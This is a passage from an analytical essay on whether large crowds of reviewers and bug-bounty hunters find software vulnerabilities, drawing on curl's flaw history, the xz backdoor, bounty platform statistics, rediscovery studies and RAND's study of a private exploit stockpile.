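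Five different people or teams found the flaws in the table, and Chazelas did not hunt vulnerabilities for a living. This is mildly encouraging for crowds, because it suggests that the person who can find a particular flaw may be someone with unusual knowledge of one program, whom no company would have thought to hire. But it can take a very long time for such a person to come along. The Bash flaw went unnoticed for 25 years, and an OpenBSD flaw went unnoticed for 27 years until an AI model found it in 2026.

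### A planted flaw in xz

The backdoor in xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include, was deliberate. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on the project and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with hidden code that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many Linux servers.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running unrelated speed tests when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March 2024, before the main stable versions of Linux had adopted the affected release.

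Freund's discovery is close to what Raymond had in mind. Many people were running test versions of Linux, the backdoor slowed down logins, and Freund had both the habit of measuring small delays and the skill to trace them. A larger crowd is more likely to include someone like him. But the discovery also depended on the attacker's mistake, since a backdoor that did not slow down logins might have gone unnoticed.

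The case has little bearing on how well crowds find accidental flaws, because an attacker who plants a flaw can work around the reviewers. Jia Tan hid most of the malicious code inside files that looked like test data, and put the part that activated it only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where developers normally read the code. In the detection formula, this brought p close to zero for everyone reading the repository. An accidental flaw may also be in a place where nobody looks, but nobody put it there to avoid review.

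### How long flaws lasted in curl

Famous cases are a poor basis for general conclusions. The complete record of a single project is a better one, and the most careful such record is that of curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet. Whenever curl's developers confirm a vulnerability, project leader Daniel Stenberg searches the code's history for the change that introduced it.

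Lack of scrutiny does not explain why flaws in curl went unnoticed. Stenberg (2026) called it one of the most widely scrutinised and audited source codes in the world in his October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The project has undergone professional audits and paid bounties for flaws, and it has been fuzzed continuously since 2017. In November 2024, its automated tests kept the equivalent of nine machines busy around the clock.

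Even so, curl's vulnerabilities have lasted for years. Stenberg's *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs* (2015) examined the 30 that curl's developers then knew of. On average, they had been in the code for 2,100 days, or almost six years, and had survived about 30 releases. By April 2021, the average was over 2,700 days, according to Stenberg's *fixed vulnerabilities were once created* (2021). Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of May 2026 gave an average of eight years and a median of seven, and described the trend as rather stable. The averages partly reflect curl's age, since curl began in 1998 and could not have had a 20-year-old flaw before 2018.

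The oldest curl flaw so far came to light in June 2026. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) traces it to a version from 22 March 2001. The flaw could make curl reuse a connection that belonged to a different identity. OSV's *CURL CVE 2026 8932* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, rates it low in severity and credits Joshua Rogers of AISLE with finding it. Stenberg, writing as bagder (2026), had announced the previous record of 24.97 years only that March.

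In 2015, Stenberg thought all 30 curl flaws were fairly obvious once someone had spotted them and would not have taken a reviewer long to understand, so he did not believe they were simply too difficult for most people to find. Most things look obvious in hindsight, so this judgement may be too harsh on the people who missed them. But if it is even roughly right, finding many of the flaws depended more on looking at the right lines with the right question in mind than on exceptional skill. A large number of moderately able searchers could in principle do that, provided they did not all look in the same places.

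People also seldom found the early flaws by reading code. Stenberg's impression from the reports, though he did not ask the reporters, was that someone usually ran into a problem, investigated it and then discovered that it affected security. This supports Raymond more than the evidence about vulnerabilities in general would suggest, because at least some vulnerabilities do cause symptoms that annoy ordinary users. It also helps explain the long delays, since such flaws go unnoticed until somebody uses the program in an unusual way. AI searchers can find flaws before that happens, and in November 2026 Stenberg noted in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the problems they report tend to be ones no user has ever run into.

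More searching has produced more discoveries in curl. Half of the 30 flaws known in 2015 had been reported in the previous two years. In 2016, when the security company Cure53 audited the code, the project repaired 24, the most in any year up to mid-2025. Its developers had published 167 by July 2025 and 215 by September 2026, and Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced 22 more for October. That makes 70 in about 15 months, compared with 30 in the project's first 16 years. Stenberg attributes the recent rise to AI tools. Most of the new finds are minor, but one of those repaired in October was only the third since 2021 that the project rated high in severity.

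In 2015 Stenberg proposed "eventually, bugs are found" as a more cynical version of Linus's law. Stenberg's *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024) suggested adding "and time" after "enough eyeballs". The bug in the title turned out to be younger, and Stenberg withdrew the record a month later. The amended law fits curl's history well, but it is little comfort to defenders. If a crowd takes seven years to find a flaw, any attacker who finds it sooner can exploit it in the meantime.

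### Flaws that the figures leave out

The famous cases show that crowds can miss serious flaws for decades, but not how often this happens. People remember Shellshock because it was both old and dangerous, and forget flaws that a reviewer caught within hours. Measuring a crowd's success rate would require counting the flaws it catches quickly, which most lists of vulnerabilities leave out. For example, AISLE reported six problems in OpenSSL that the developers fixed before the code appeared in any release. None received a CVE number, so they won't lower the average age of OpenSSL's known flaws.

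Curl's record avoids the bias towards famous cases, but it too omits flaws that reviewers caught before release, which makes the crowd look slower than it is. It also omits flaws that nobody has found yet, which makes the crowd look faster, and this second effect can be large.

Suppose a project is 28 years old, as curl is, and has added ten vulnerabilities every year. Each has the same steady chance of discovery, and people find half within seven years. By now they would have found about 185 of the 280. The median age of those 185 at discovery would be only about 4.5 years, because many of the vulnerabilities that take longer to find would still be undiscovered. People would have found about 28 of the 30 vulnerabilities from the project's first three years but only about 4 of the 30 from its last three. The newest code would therefore seem seven times as safe as the oldest, even though the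 project added the same number of vulnerabilities in both periods.

Real flaws vary in difficulty, so the hardest would stay hidden for much longer than in this example.

Flaws in curl have also gone unnoticed for years. In July 2025, *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2025) counted 87 known vulnerabilities in a version from the end of 2013. Eleven months later, *A curl mountain movie* (Stenberg, 2026) put the highest total for any version at 101, for version 7.34.0, released in December 2013. People were still finding more than one flaw a month in twelve-year-old code. Stenberg warned that the counts for at least the most recent six to ten years would probably change in the same way, so the low numbers for recent versions are only weak evidence that curl has become safer.

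Researchers can look only for indirect signs of how many flaws remain undiscovered. In *Approaching zero bugs*, Stenberg (2026) proposed using the age of newly reported flaws as one such sign. If nearly all flaws had been found, the old ones would soon run out and the project would be fixing only recent mistakes. In May 2026, the median age was stable at seven years, which gave no sign that this was happening.

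The median age of reported flaws can also hold steady while the supply of old flaws is running out. If a new kind of searcher suddenly becomes able to find old flaws, it will report many of them at first, so the median age will stay high or even rise while the number left falls. Curl's figures for 2026 fit that explanation, but they also fit a very large stock of old flaws that the new searchers have barely begun to reduce. The median age should distinguish the two within a few years, because it will fall only if the old flaws are running out.

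## What bug bounty records show about top hunters and the rest

Curl's records are good for dating flaws, but bug bounty records are better for seeing who finds them, because whoever runs a bounty programme has to know whom to pay. Large firms such as Google and Facebook run their own programmes. Many other companies use a platform, usually HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which connects them with bug hunters, who look for flaws in the hope of a bounty.

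Bug bounty records show large differences between hunters, but they don't show that a handful of hunters found nearly everything. If a handful had, companies could hire them and ignore everyone else.

### How unequal the hunters are

*Fixing a Hole*, a Facebook-funded study by Ryan Ellis and colleagues, counted finds per hunter in 61 HackerOne programmes over 23 months and in Facebook's own programme over 45 months. According to *On Bounties and Boffins*, a review by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, the 7% of hunters with ten or more finds earned 1,622 bounties and the other 93% earned 2,523. The top 7% therefore earned 39% of the bounties, about eight and a half times as many per hunter as the rest.

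The top 1% were even further ahead. The six on HackerOne earned 161 bounties, about 27 each, and the seven at Facebook earned 274, about 39 each. Together they earned about 10% of all the bounties. The six on HackerOne sold flaws to nearly five programmes each on average, so familiarity with one company's software can't explain their success.

Trail of Bits, which sells security consulting, concluded that an elite few do the real work and that hiring consultants would be more practical than running a bounty programme. Its figures fit this conclusion poorly. A company that had dealt only with the top 7% of hunters would have missed 61% of the flaws found, unless those hunters had later found the same flaws themselves.

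Other researchers drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Chinese data. Zhao, Grossklags and Chen (2014), in *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors*, analysed three and a half years of reports to Wooyun, then the main Chinese programme for disclosing flaws in websites. Its 3,254 hunters had sent 16,446 reports, about five each. According to Campus Technology's *Research Examines Role of White Hat Hacker Community* (2015), the researchers concluded that the whole community, rather than a few experts, plays the key role. Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015), in *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems*, added data from HackerOne and found large and growing communities on both sites.

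Crowds are well suited to finding flaws in websites, because many of these flaws are of familiar types that a moderately skilled person can learn to recognise. Even there, *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018), a study of the Open Bug Bounty platform, found a large productivity gap between hunters, although many were productive. The gap probably reflects differences in knowledge and the use of automated tools. An advantage that comes from a better scanner is easier for others to copy than one that comes from talent.

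### Browsers, and who gets the money

Browsers are a harder test than websites, since their makers employ strong security teams and attackers pay well for ways to break in. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner found in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013) that Google had paid about $580,000 over three years for 501 bounties in Chrome, and that Mozilla had paid about $570,000 for flaws in Firefox. iTnews reported in *Study finds bug bounties an economic incentive* that Mozilla's payments covered 190 bounties. Each company was spending less than $200,000 a year, perhaps the full cost of one experienced specialist. It is hard to imagine one employee finding 167 flaws a year in Chrome, as the hunters did. But Google paid only for successful searches, so the hunters also worked many hours without pay.

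Few people earned bounties for finding flaws in Chrome in 2024, though well over a billion people used the browser. According to Google (2025), the company received 337 valid reports of different flaws that year and paid 137 hunters a total of $3.4 million. That is about 2.5 reports per paid hunter and $10,000 per report, nearly nine times the average payment that Finifter and colleagues found.

heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* reports that Google paid $17.1 million to 747 hunters across all its programmes in 2025, compared with $11.8 million to 660 hunters in 2024. Payments grew by 45% and the number of paid hunters by 13%. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* says the top hunter earned $811,000. It gives this figure just after a $3.7 million total for Chrome, but its source is "the company's leaderboard", which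 may cover every programme. The top hunter therefore earned either 22% of the Chrome money or about 5% of everything Google paid.

HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) covers July 2024 to June 2025, when its programmes paid $81 million and received about 84,900 valid reports. The top hunter earned $1.08 million and the top ten earned $7.6 million. The report also gives $31.8 million for the "Top 100 all-time earners", which must be their earnings for that year, or 39% of the $81 million, because it is too small to be a lifetime total. By October 2023, according to *HackerOne awarded over $300 million bug hunters* (Paganini, 2023), thirty hunters had each passed $1 million and one of them had passed $4 million, so those thirty alone had earned at least $33 million. If HackerOne chose the hundred by their lifetime earnings, the hundred who earned the most that year made at least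 $31.8 million.

Bugcrowd's payments became less concentrated as the platform grew. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) found from Bugcrowd's internal records that the top 100 hunters earned 43% of rewards in 2017 and 23% in 2020.

| Record | Period | Top group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 HackerOne programmes and Facebook | 23 and 45 months | Top 7% | 39% of bounties |
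| The same | The same | Top 1% (13 people) | 10% of bounties |
| Bugcrowd | 2017 | Top 100 | 43% of payments |
| Bugcrowd | 2020 | Top 100 | 23% of payments |
| HackerOne | July 2024 to June 2025 | Top 10 | 9% of payments |
| HackerOne | July 2024 to June 2025 | Top 100 | At least 39% of payments |

The leading group took less than half in every row. Those shares are still large for so few people, and a company that drove its best hunters away would notice the loss.

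### Finds and hunters in 35 programmes

Thomas Maillart and colleagues asked what additional hunters contribute. For *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, they collected the rewards that 35 public HackerOne programmes had paid up to February 2016. Across these programmes, the number of flaws found, B, grew with the number of hunters, h, as

B ∝ h^1.10.

A programme with ten times as many hunters therefore had about 12.6 times as many finds. The records show no sign of the diminishing returns that Robert Glass expected after the fourth reviewer.

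The finds per hunter within a programme followed a power law, P(X > x) ∝ 1/x^1.63, so only about one in 43 hunters who pass a given number of finds also passes ten times that number. If the rule held down to a single find, the top fraction q of hunters would make q^(1 − 1/1.63), or about q^0.39, of all finds. The top 7% would make 36% of them, close to the 39% that Ellis and colleagues counted. The top 1% would make 17%, more than the 10% in their data. A limit on how much the very best hunters can find in one place could explain the difference.

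Maillart and colleagues report a limit on one hunter's finds, but it is about 40 in their text and about 400 in the figure caption. No individual could have found most of the flaws in a busy programme if the limit was 40, though an exceptional hunter might have if it was 400. Forty seems more likely, because only nine of the 35 programmes had at least 90 finds from all their hunters combined, and the HackerOne leaders in *Fixing a Hole* averaged 27 finds across nearly five programmes.

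A typical programme's weekly finds fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. When a programme was ten times as old, it was still receiving about 40% as many finds per week, whereas the 1/t rule of Brady and colleagues would give 10%. Weekly finds in Twitter's programme hardly fell.

Part of this decline probably came from hunters leaving for new programmes. For each new programme that opened in a given month, existing programmes received about 1.2 fewer reports each. Hunters had good financial reasons to move, because the expected payoff within one programme fell as they found more bugs. The chance of reaching a k-th find fell as k^−1.85 while the cumulative reward rose as k^1.40, so the expected payoff fell as k^−0.45. Across all programmes, the expected payoff rose slightly, as k^0.19.

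This weakens the main conclusion of Maillart and colleagues, who argue that hunters complement one another instead of being interchangeable. They present their results as a validation of Brady's idea that each new tester brings a different environment. On this view, hunters stop after a few finds because they have found all the bugs their particular skills can uncover. But they may have left only because there was easier money elsewhere. Maillart and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know how long anyone had searched.

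The exponent of 1.10 is even harder to interpret. A famous company with a lot of software and generous rewards will attract many hunters and also have many flaws to find, so the two numbers would rise together even if extra hunters added little. Since the data consist of rewards, they also seem to leave out anyone who searched and found nothing, or who reported a flaw second. If so, every hunter counted was the first to report at least one flaw, and the total number of flaws will almost inevitably grow roughly in step with the number of hunters.

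### The surge of 2020

A better test would add hunters for a reason unrelated to the software. The pandemic came close to providing such a test. In spring 2020 many people suddenly lost work or had more free time, and some of them turned to bug bounties. Zrahia and colleagues compared Bugcrowd's records for March to May of each year from 2017 to 2021. The records included duplicate reports and private programmes, which admit hunters only by invitation. From spring 2019 to spring 2020, the number of active hunters rose by 72% and the number of reports rose from 21,157 to 53,098.

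| March to May | Valid reports, 2019 | Valid reports, 2020 | Different flaws, 2019 | Different flaws, 2020 | First reports as share of valid ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public programmes | 5,417 | 17,429 | 1,109 | 1,145 | 20% to 7% |
| Private programmes | 4,108 | 8,435 | 2,335 | 3,087 | 57% to 37% |
| All | 9,525 | 25,864 | 3,444 | 4,232 | 36% to 16% |

The public programmes received 12,012 more valid reports than the year before, but the number of different flaws reported rose by only 36, about one for every 330 extra reports. Across the whole platform, duplicates made up 95% of the increase in valid reports. The number of different flaws rose by 23%, only slightly more than the 21% rise of the previous year, when there was no surge. If finds had grown in proportion to h^1.10, the extra hunters would have brought 82% more flaws.

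Hunters who joined during those three months sent 20,118 reports, of which 53% were valid, compared with 32% for those who had joined in the spring of 2019. The newcomers could find real flaws, but somebody else had already reported most of them. Hunters in India and Turkey sent 93% of the additional reports. Their finds may have overlapped so much partly because many of them had learned from the same tutorials or used the same free tools, but Zrahia and colleagues did not study how anyone searched.

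Bugcrowd's rules probably added to the duplicates. In programmes that paid money, the second hunter to report a bug still earned points, and points led to invitations to private programmes. Other programmes gave only points. The share of first reports fell by 70% in the points-only programmes and by 30% in the paying ones, so the overall drop partly reflects beginners building a reputation where that was easiest.

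Zrahia and colleagues blame a shortage of programmes that newcomers could join. The number of active public programmes rose only from 118 to 131. Private programmes nearly doubled, from 271 to 517, but most newcomers could not get into them. They calculate that hunters would have found more than twice as many different flaws if enough programmes had opened to keep the share of first reports at 36 or 37%. This assumes that the newcomers would have done as well in new programmes as hunters normally do, which is plausible because nobody has yet reported the easy flaws there.

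It supports spreading a crowd over more software. A company that wants a more thorough search of one product should pay more attention to the public programmes, where valid reports more than tripled but the number of different flaws rose by only 3%. Three months is a short time, and the extra hunters were mostly beginners, so experienced hunters might have done much better. Still, the public programmes provide the strongest evidence in the bounty records that a larger crowd can mostly report the same flaws again.

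### When another hunter is worth having

The HackerOne and Bugcrowd results are compatible. Maillart and colleagues compared programmes with different software and different hunters, most of whom had chosen where to look. The surge on Bugcrowd brought thousands of similar beginners to software that others had already searched. An additional hunter helps most in a programme that few people have examined, or whose existing hunters all search in similar ways.

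Growth in the number of hunters could explain most of the steady fall in the leaders' share of Bugcrowd's payments, because a hundred people are a smaller fraction of a larger crowd. The number of hunters active each spring grew about 3.8 times from 2017 to 2020. If payments followed the same power law as finds, that growth alone would have reduced the top 100's share from 43% to about 26%, close to the 23% that Zrahia and colleagues observed. The leaders may therefore have been as far ahead of the typical hunter in 2020 as they were in 2017.

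Between 71 and 76% of the hunters who joined Bugcrowd from 2017 to 2020 had left by their second year. Hunters who joined in 2017 were the first to report the bug in 29% of their valid reports that year, and this share rose to 48% in 2020. They may have learned from experience, or the weakest of them may have given up. Hunters with good records also receive more invitations to private programmes, where they have fewer rivals. In any case, a platform that stopped recruiting beginners would eventually have fewer experts.

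AI systems have also joined the crowd. Autonomous agents sent more than 560 valid reports to HackerOne's programmes, according to HackerOne (2025). That is 0.7% of the year's total, or about 1.6% of five months' worth, the period covered by HackerOne's review of the agents. About half of the agents' reports were valid, and the agents were best at finding simple flaws that a conventional scanner can also detect. These figures describe the agents of mid-2025 and are a poor guide to those of late 2026.

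Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, still defends the crowd for its variety. In an interview for *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), she argued that people bring different skills and ideas about how to attack a system, while adding AI models trained on similar data and aimed at the same targets does not necessarily bring the same variety. HackerOne makes its money from human hunters, so it has a financial interest in this view. But the surge on Bugcrowd supports her point that adding more of the same does not necessarily add variety, and suggests that this applies to people too.

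According to HackerOne (2026), its programmes received 92,194 valid reports and paid $89.1 million from July 2025 to June 2026, about 9% and 10% more than in the previous year. Over two years, however, the number of valid reports still waiting for a fix grew by 131%, so for many of these companies another hunter would mainly add to the backlog.

### What counts and payments hide

Counts of vulnerabilities found don't measure severity, and only 28% of the valid reports in HackerOne's 2025 figures were high or critical. According to Trail of Bits, the leading hunters in *Fixing a Hole* also reported the most critical flaws, so their 39% share of the bounties probably understates their contribution to security.

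Payments depend on both the severity of the flaw and how rich the target is. HackerOne lists a median reward of $60,000 for a critical flaw in cryptocurrency programmes and $3,000 in telecommunications, so a hunter could rank much higher by earnings simply by choosing cryptocurrency. Comparing earnings within a single programme is fairer. Chrome's largest reward in 2024 was $100,115, about ten times its average per valid report, so someone with one excellent find could earn more than someone with nine average ones.

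Neither measure accounts for effort. In HackerOne's survey of 1,825 hunters, 29% hunted for at least 30 hours a week and 31% for between one and nine. Someone who hunts for 40 hours a week would find about eight times as many flaws as an equally skilled person who hunts for five, which is nearly the whole gap between the top 7% and everyone else in *Fixing a Hole*. The records also omit failed searches, because programmes pay by the flaw and not by the hour. In *An Examination of the Bug Bounty Marketplace*, Schneier recommends a report by Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens that describes hunting as insecure gig work because hunters are paid this way.

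The best hunters also adjust their effort to what a programme offers. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) examines an increase in Google's rewards, which brought in more high-value reports from both veterans and newcomers. HackerOne looked at 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a programme cut its bounties by at least a fifth. In the next twelve weeks, valid reports fell by 22% on average, and critical ones by half. Reports tend to decline as a programme ages, so the cuts may not explain the whole drop. But age does not readily explain why critical reports fell so much further. One possible reason is that people who can find severe flaws have more choice about where to work.

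Some of the most productive accounts may belong to teams. Trail of Bits' reviewer suspected this but offered no evidence, and HackerOne has since begun to list collectives on its leaderboard. A five-person team that shares an account would look like one exceptional hunter. Ellis and colleagues also could not match people between HackerOne and Facebook, so someone who was successful at both would appear in their data as two hunters.

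Private programmes make it even harder to separate skill from opportunity. They made up 88% of the active programmes on Bugcrowd in 2020, but the studies of public data by Zhao, Maillart and their colleagues exclude them. Hunters get into private programmes by doing well elsewhere, and then face fewer rivals. In the spring of 2019, 57% of valid reports in private programmes were the first to describe their bug, compared with 20% in public ones. A small early lead can therefore grow into a large one, even between hunters of equal ability.

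Companies that know their hunters well seem to think it is worth selecting for skill. Google held four invitation-only events in 2025. By the figures in its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, it paid about $2.9 million for flaws that guests reported there, or 17% of the year's total. One event on cloud software accounted for $1.6 million, from 130 reports. Ellis and colleagues also favoured invitations, partly because sorting through bad reports is expensive: only 4 to 5% of reports to the public programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub had qualified for payment. In July 2026 GitHub split its programme into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

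A bounty normally goes to whoever reports a flaw first, so it is hard to tell what a company would lose without its best hunters. Trail of Bits' reviewer suspected that some leaders specialise in a few kinds of critical flaw and watch for new programmes where they can find them quickly. Other hunters might have reported those flaws a week later. Without its top seven hunters, Facebook might still have learned of most of the 274 flaws they reported, or of hardly any. Bugcrowd's records of duplicate reports could help answer this question for its own top 100, but Zrahia and colleagues did not report how often other hunters found the same flaws.

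## Whether crowds find the flaws that elite attackers hold

Bounty records list the flaws a crowd has found, but protection depends on how many of those flaws an attacker also holds. Suppose an attacker holds 50 zero-days in a product, and a crowd finds and repairs 2,000 flaws in it over a year. If three flaws are on both lists, the attacker loses 6% of the zero-days and can still use the other 47. Those three flaws are only 0.15% of the crowd's repairs, though other repairs may have stopped other attackers. Users need the 6% figure to judge how safe they are, while a company deciding whether the search was worth its cost should also consider the 0.15%.

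### How elite teams work

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 as a team of full-time researchers who look for zero-days in widely used software, whoever makes it. They report each flaw to the maker and normally allow 90 days for a fix before publishing the details. Commercial spyware companies also look for such flaws, but they keep them secret and sell governments the means to use them.

In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, recovered a spyware exploit from a Saudi activist's phone and attributed it to the Israeli company NSO Group. The exploit could take over an iPhone through a message that the owner never had to open. Ian Beer and Samuel Groß of Project Zero analysed it and ranked it among the most sophisticated they had seen. Its sophistication lay in what NSO's engineers had built on a fairly ordinary flaw, an arithmetic error in code for reading an old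 image format. Many people could probably have found that flaw, though very few could have written the exploit. If a crowd had reported the flaw in time, the exploit would have been useless. No one did, and Citizen Lab believed that NSO had been using the exploit for at least seven months when Apple repaired the flaw.

RAND, an American research institute, obtained rare data on such a team for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). The data came from a private group, called BUSBY in the report. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. After finding a usable flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. One exploit in ten took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955. A team like this also has to buy the devices it wants to attack, set up a test laboratory, and revise its exploits whenever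 the target software changes.

Most bounty hunters can't work like that, because someone paid only for being first with a valid report has little reason to spend three months on a target that may yield nothing. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues surveyed hunters and interviewed 24 of them. The hunters chose programmes mainly by the pay and the range of software they could test, and looked for signs that a find was likely. Many valued the flexibility of the work but found the uncertainty stressful.

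Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) point out in *Taking Stock* that an intelligence agency probably has the skill to combine several low-value flaws into one working exploit, while a weaker group may have to wait for a flaw that works on its own. A bounty programme may therefore rate a flaw as minor even though an elite attacker depends on it. Fixing that flaw would break the exploit, so a crowd's modest finds can matter more than their severity ratings suggest.

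### Rescorla's case against looking

If attackers and defenders seldom find the same flaws, defenders may be wasting their time, or worse. Rescorla made this argument in 2004. When someone reports a flaw and the maker publishes a repair, attackers learn about the flaw too, and they can use it against everyone who is slow to install the repair. Call the damage from those attacks A. If the finder keeps quiet instead, there is a probability p that an attacker will find the flaw independently. The attacker will then do some damage in secret, S, before the flaw becomes public and the damage A follows anyway. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected damage only if

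p(S + A) > A.

To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, an attacker is very unlikely to find any particular one. Rescorla admitted that p could not be zero, since people occasionally find the same flaw, but thought this happened mostly with obvious flaws.

Rescorla also considered the case most favourable to reporting, in which attackers eventually find every flaw. His data on 1,391 vulnerabilities were consistent with half of them being found in as little as about two and a half years. Waiting still had some value, because people generally prefer a later loss to the same loss now. If they discount future losses by 3% a year, secret attacks would have to add about 12% to the damage for reporting to be worthwhile. He doubted that they would add that much, partly because of a claim that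 attackers' secrets leak after about a month.

Bruce Schneier held nearly the opposite view. He wrote in a 2014 article that when one person finds a vulnerability, another person probably found it recently or will find it soon. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) quotes the article.

### Counting second discoveries

Ozment, who later co-wrote the study of OpenBSD's flaws, tested Rescorla's assumption in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. The bulletins credited someone with reporting 182 of their 288 flaws. For 14 of the 182 (7.69%), two or three people had found the flaw independently. Since people credited for the same flaw might have been working together, Ozment checked their independence through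 their own announcements or by email.

Ozment could count second reports only until Microsoft released a fix, because after that nobody had much reason to report the flaw again. The fix usually took less than three months. In the two slowest cases, which took 18 and 25 months or more, he dated a second report to well over a year after the first. If Microsoft had fixed those two flaws sooner, it would have looked as if only one person had been able to find each of them.

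Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, nearly all of them serious. They found that 340, or 12.7%, were reported by more than one party. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that project's records are poor and list a single finder for Heartbleed, although two groups found it.

These figures correct the first version of the study, by Herr and colleagues, which gave rates of 15 to 20%, as The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier explained that they had trusted the duplicate labels in Chromium's database. Google's automatic testing system had created many of those duplicates by reporting the same flaw twice, and some people had done the same. Checking Chrome's records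 by hand lowered the rate. The first version had also suggested that flaws the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, kept secret might be the source of up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They withdrew this claim because nobody outside the agency knows what kinds of flaw it holds.

Their data also suggest that some flaws are much easier to find than others. About 20% of Chrome's rediscovered flaws had two or more duplicates, compared with the 6% or so expected if all its flaws had been equally easy to find and had stayed open equally long. For Firefox and Android the share was around 30%, compared with about 7% and 12% expected under the same assumptions. Differences in how long flaws stayed open could explain part of this, but a small group of flaws that many people can find would be a simpler explanation.

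Atefi and colleagues had the most data, with 25,358 valid reports of security flaws in Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 in Firefox from 2012 to 2022. They separated flaws in stable releases, which ordinary users run, from flaws that affected only development releases, which are mostly for testers.

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
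| Flaws found more than once | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days until repair | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

Chromium's stable releases had 6.5 times as many outside reporters as its development releases, and flaws in them stayed open 6.5 times as long, but the share of flaws that people rediscovered was only twice as large. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in stable releases are harder to find, since testers have already removed many of the easy ones. Firefox's stable releases also had more reporters than its development releases but a lower rate of rediscovery, although their flaws stayed open for less time. Attackers mostly need flaws in stable releases, where a crowd's finds are likely to overlap least with theirs.

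In both browsers, someone was most likely to rediscover a flaw in the first days after the first report. The chance then fell, even for unrepaired flaws, so a flaw that nobody rediscovers early may stay hidden for a long time.

Ozment suggested that such clusters form because people use similar tools and because, when someone describes a new type of flaw or an overlooked target, many others go looking for more. Between August and October 2004, for example, people published 22 flaws in software that reads image files. Herr and colleagues noted that anyone who had followed Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich, both then at Project Zero, would have known that Microsoft's malware scanner was a good place to look. Elite researchers can help defenders by leading a crowd to a neglected target. But if people mostly rediscover flaws by following the same lead, they are less likely to find the flaws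 of an attacker who works on something unfashionable.

The evidence counts against both sides of the dispute. People do not find flaws in random order, and in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Ozment later criticised most models for treating discoveries as independent. But no study found rediscovery to be close to "likely", as Schneier had called it. Even for Android, nearly four in five flaws had only one known finder.

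### Staff, outside hunters and attackers

Outsiders reported different kinds of flaws in Chromium and Firefox than the companies' own staff and tools did. In Chromium, 79% of outsiders' reports concerned stable releases, compared with 50% of internal ones. Internal reports most often described errors in handling the boundaries of memory, while outsiders most often reported the use of memory that the program had already released. In Firefox, staff most often reported flaws in the part that speeds up JavaScript, while outsiders most often reported flaws in the code that represents the page. Atefi and colleagues take these differences as evidence that outsiders complement a company's own team. That seems right, although the groups may differ as much in where they choose to look as in what they are able to find.

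There is much less evidence about the flaws attackers exploit. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. All 37 Chromium flaws affected stable releases, and 71% were high-severity, compared with 45% of outsiders' reports. Of the exploited Firefox flaws, 62.5% were critical, compared with 26% of outsiders' reports. Atefi and colleagues conclude that bounties should steer hunters towards the flaws attackers use.

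Attackers would show this preference even if they found the same flaws as everyone else, because they have no use for a minor flaw in a version that only testers run. Comparing where crowds and attackers look is more informative, but the results are mixed. Memory-boundary errors were the most common type of exploited flaw in both browsers, and hunters often reported them too. But in Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component called XPConnect, which hunters rarely reported on, though with 18 cases this could easily be chance.

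These 55 flaws are also an imperfect sample of what attackers hold, because a flaw entered the records only if someone noticed an attack that used it. The best-hidden exploits are therefore missing. The records do not show whether attackers found each flaw before the browser's makers did, and some attackers may have learned of a flaw from the published fix.

### A private stock of exploits

The RAND study avoids this problem because it started with a private stock and checked how much of it became public. Ablon and Bogart had information on 207 exploits that BUSBY had built or bought between 2002 and 2016. More than half used flaws that were still unknown to the public in March 2016. Outsiders found and published 0.87% of the flaws in the stock in a typical 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over all 14 years.

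Exploits for flaws that BUSBY found itself lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. This is hard to reconcile with Rescorla's figure of a month, at least for a team that guards its secrets well. Exploits that the group bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because the sellers had found easier flaws or sold the same ones to several buyers.

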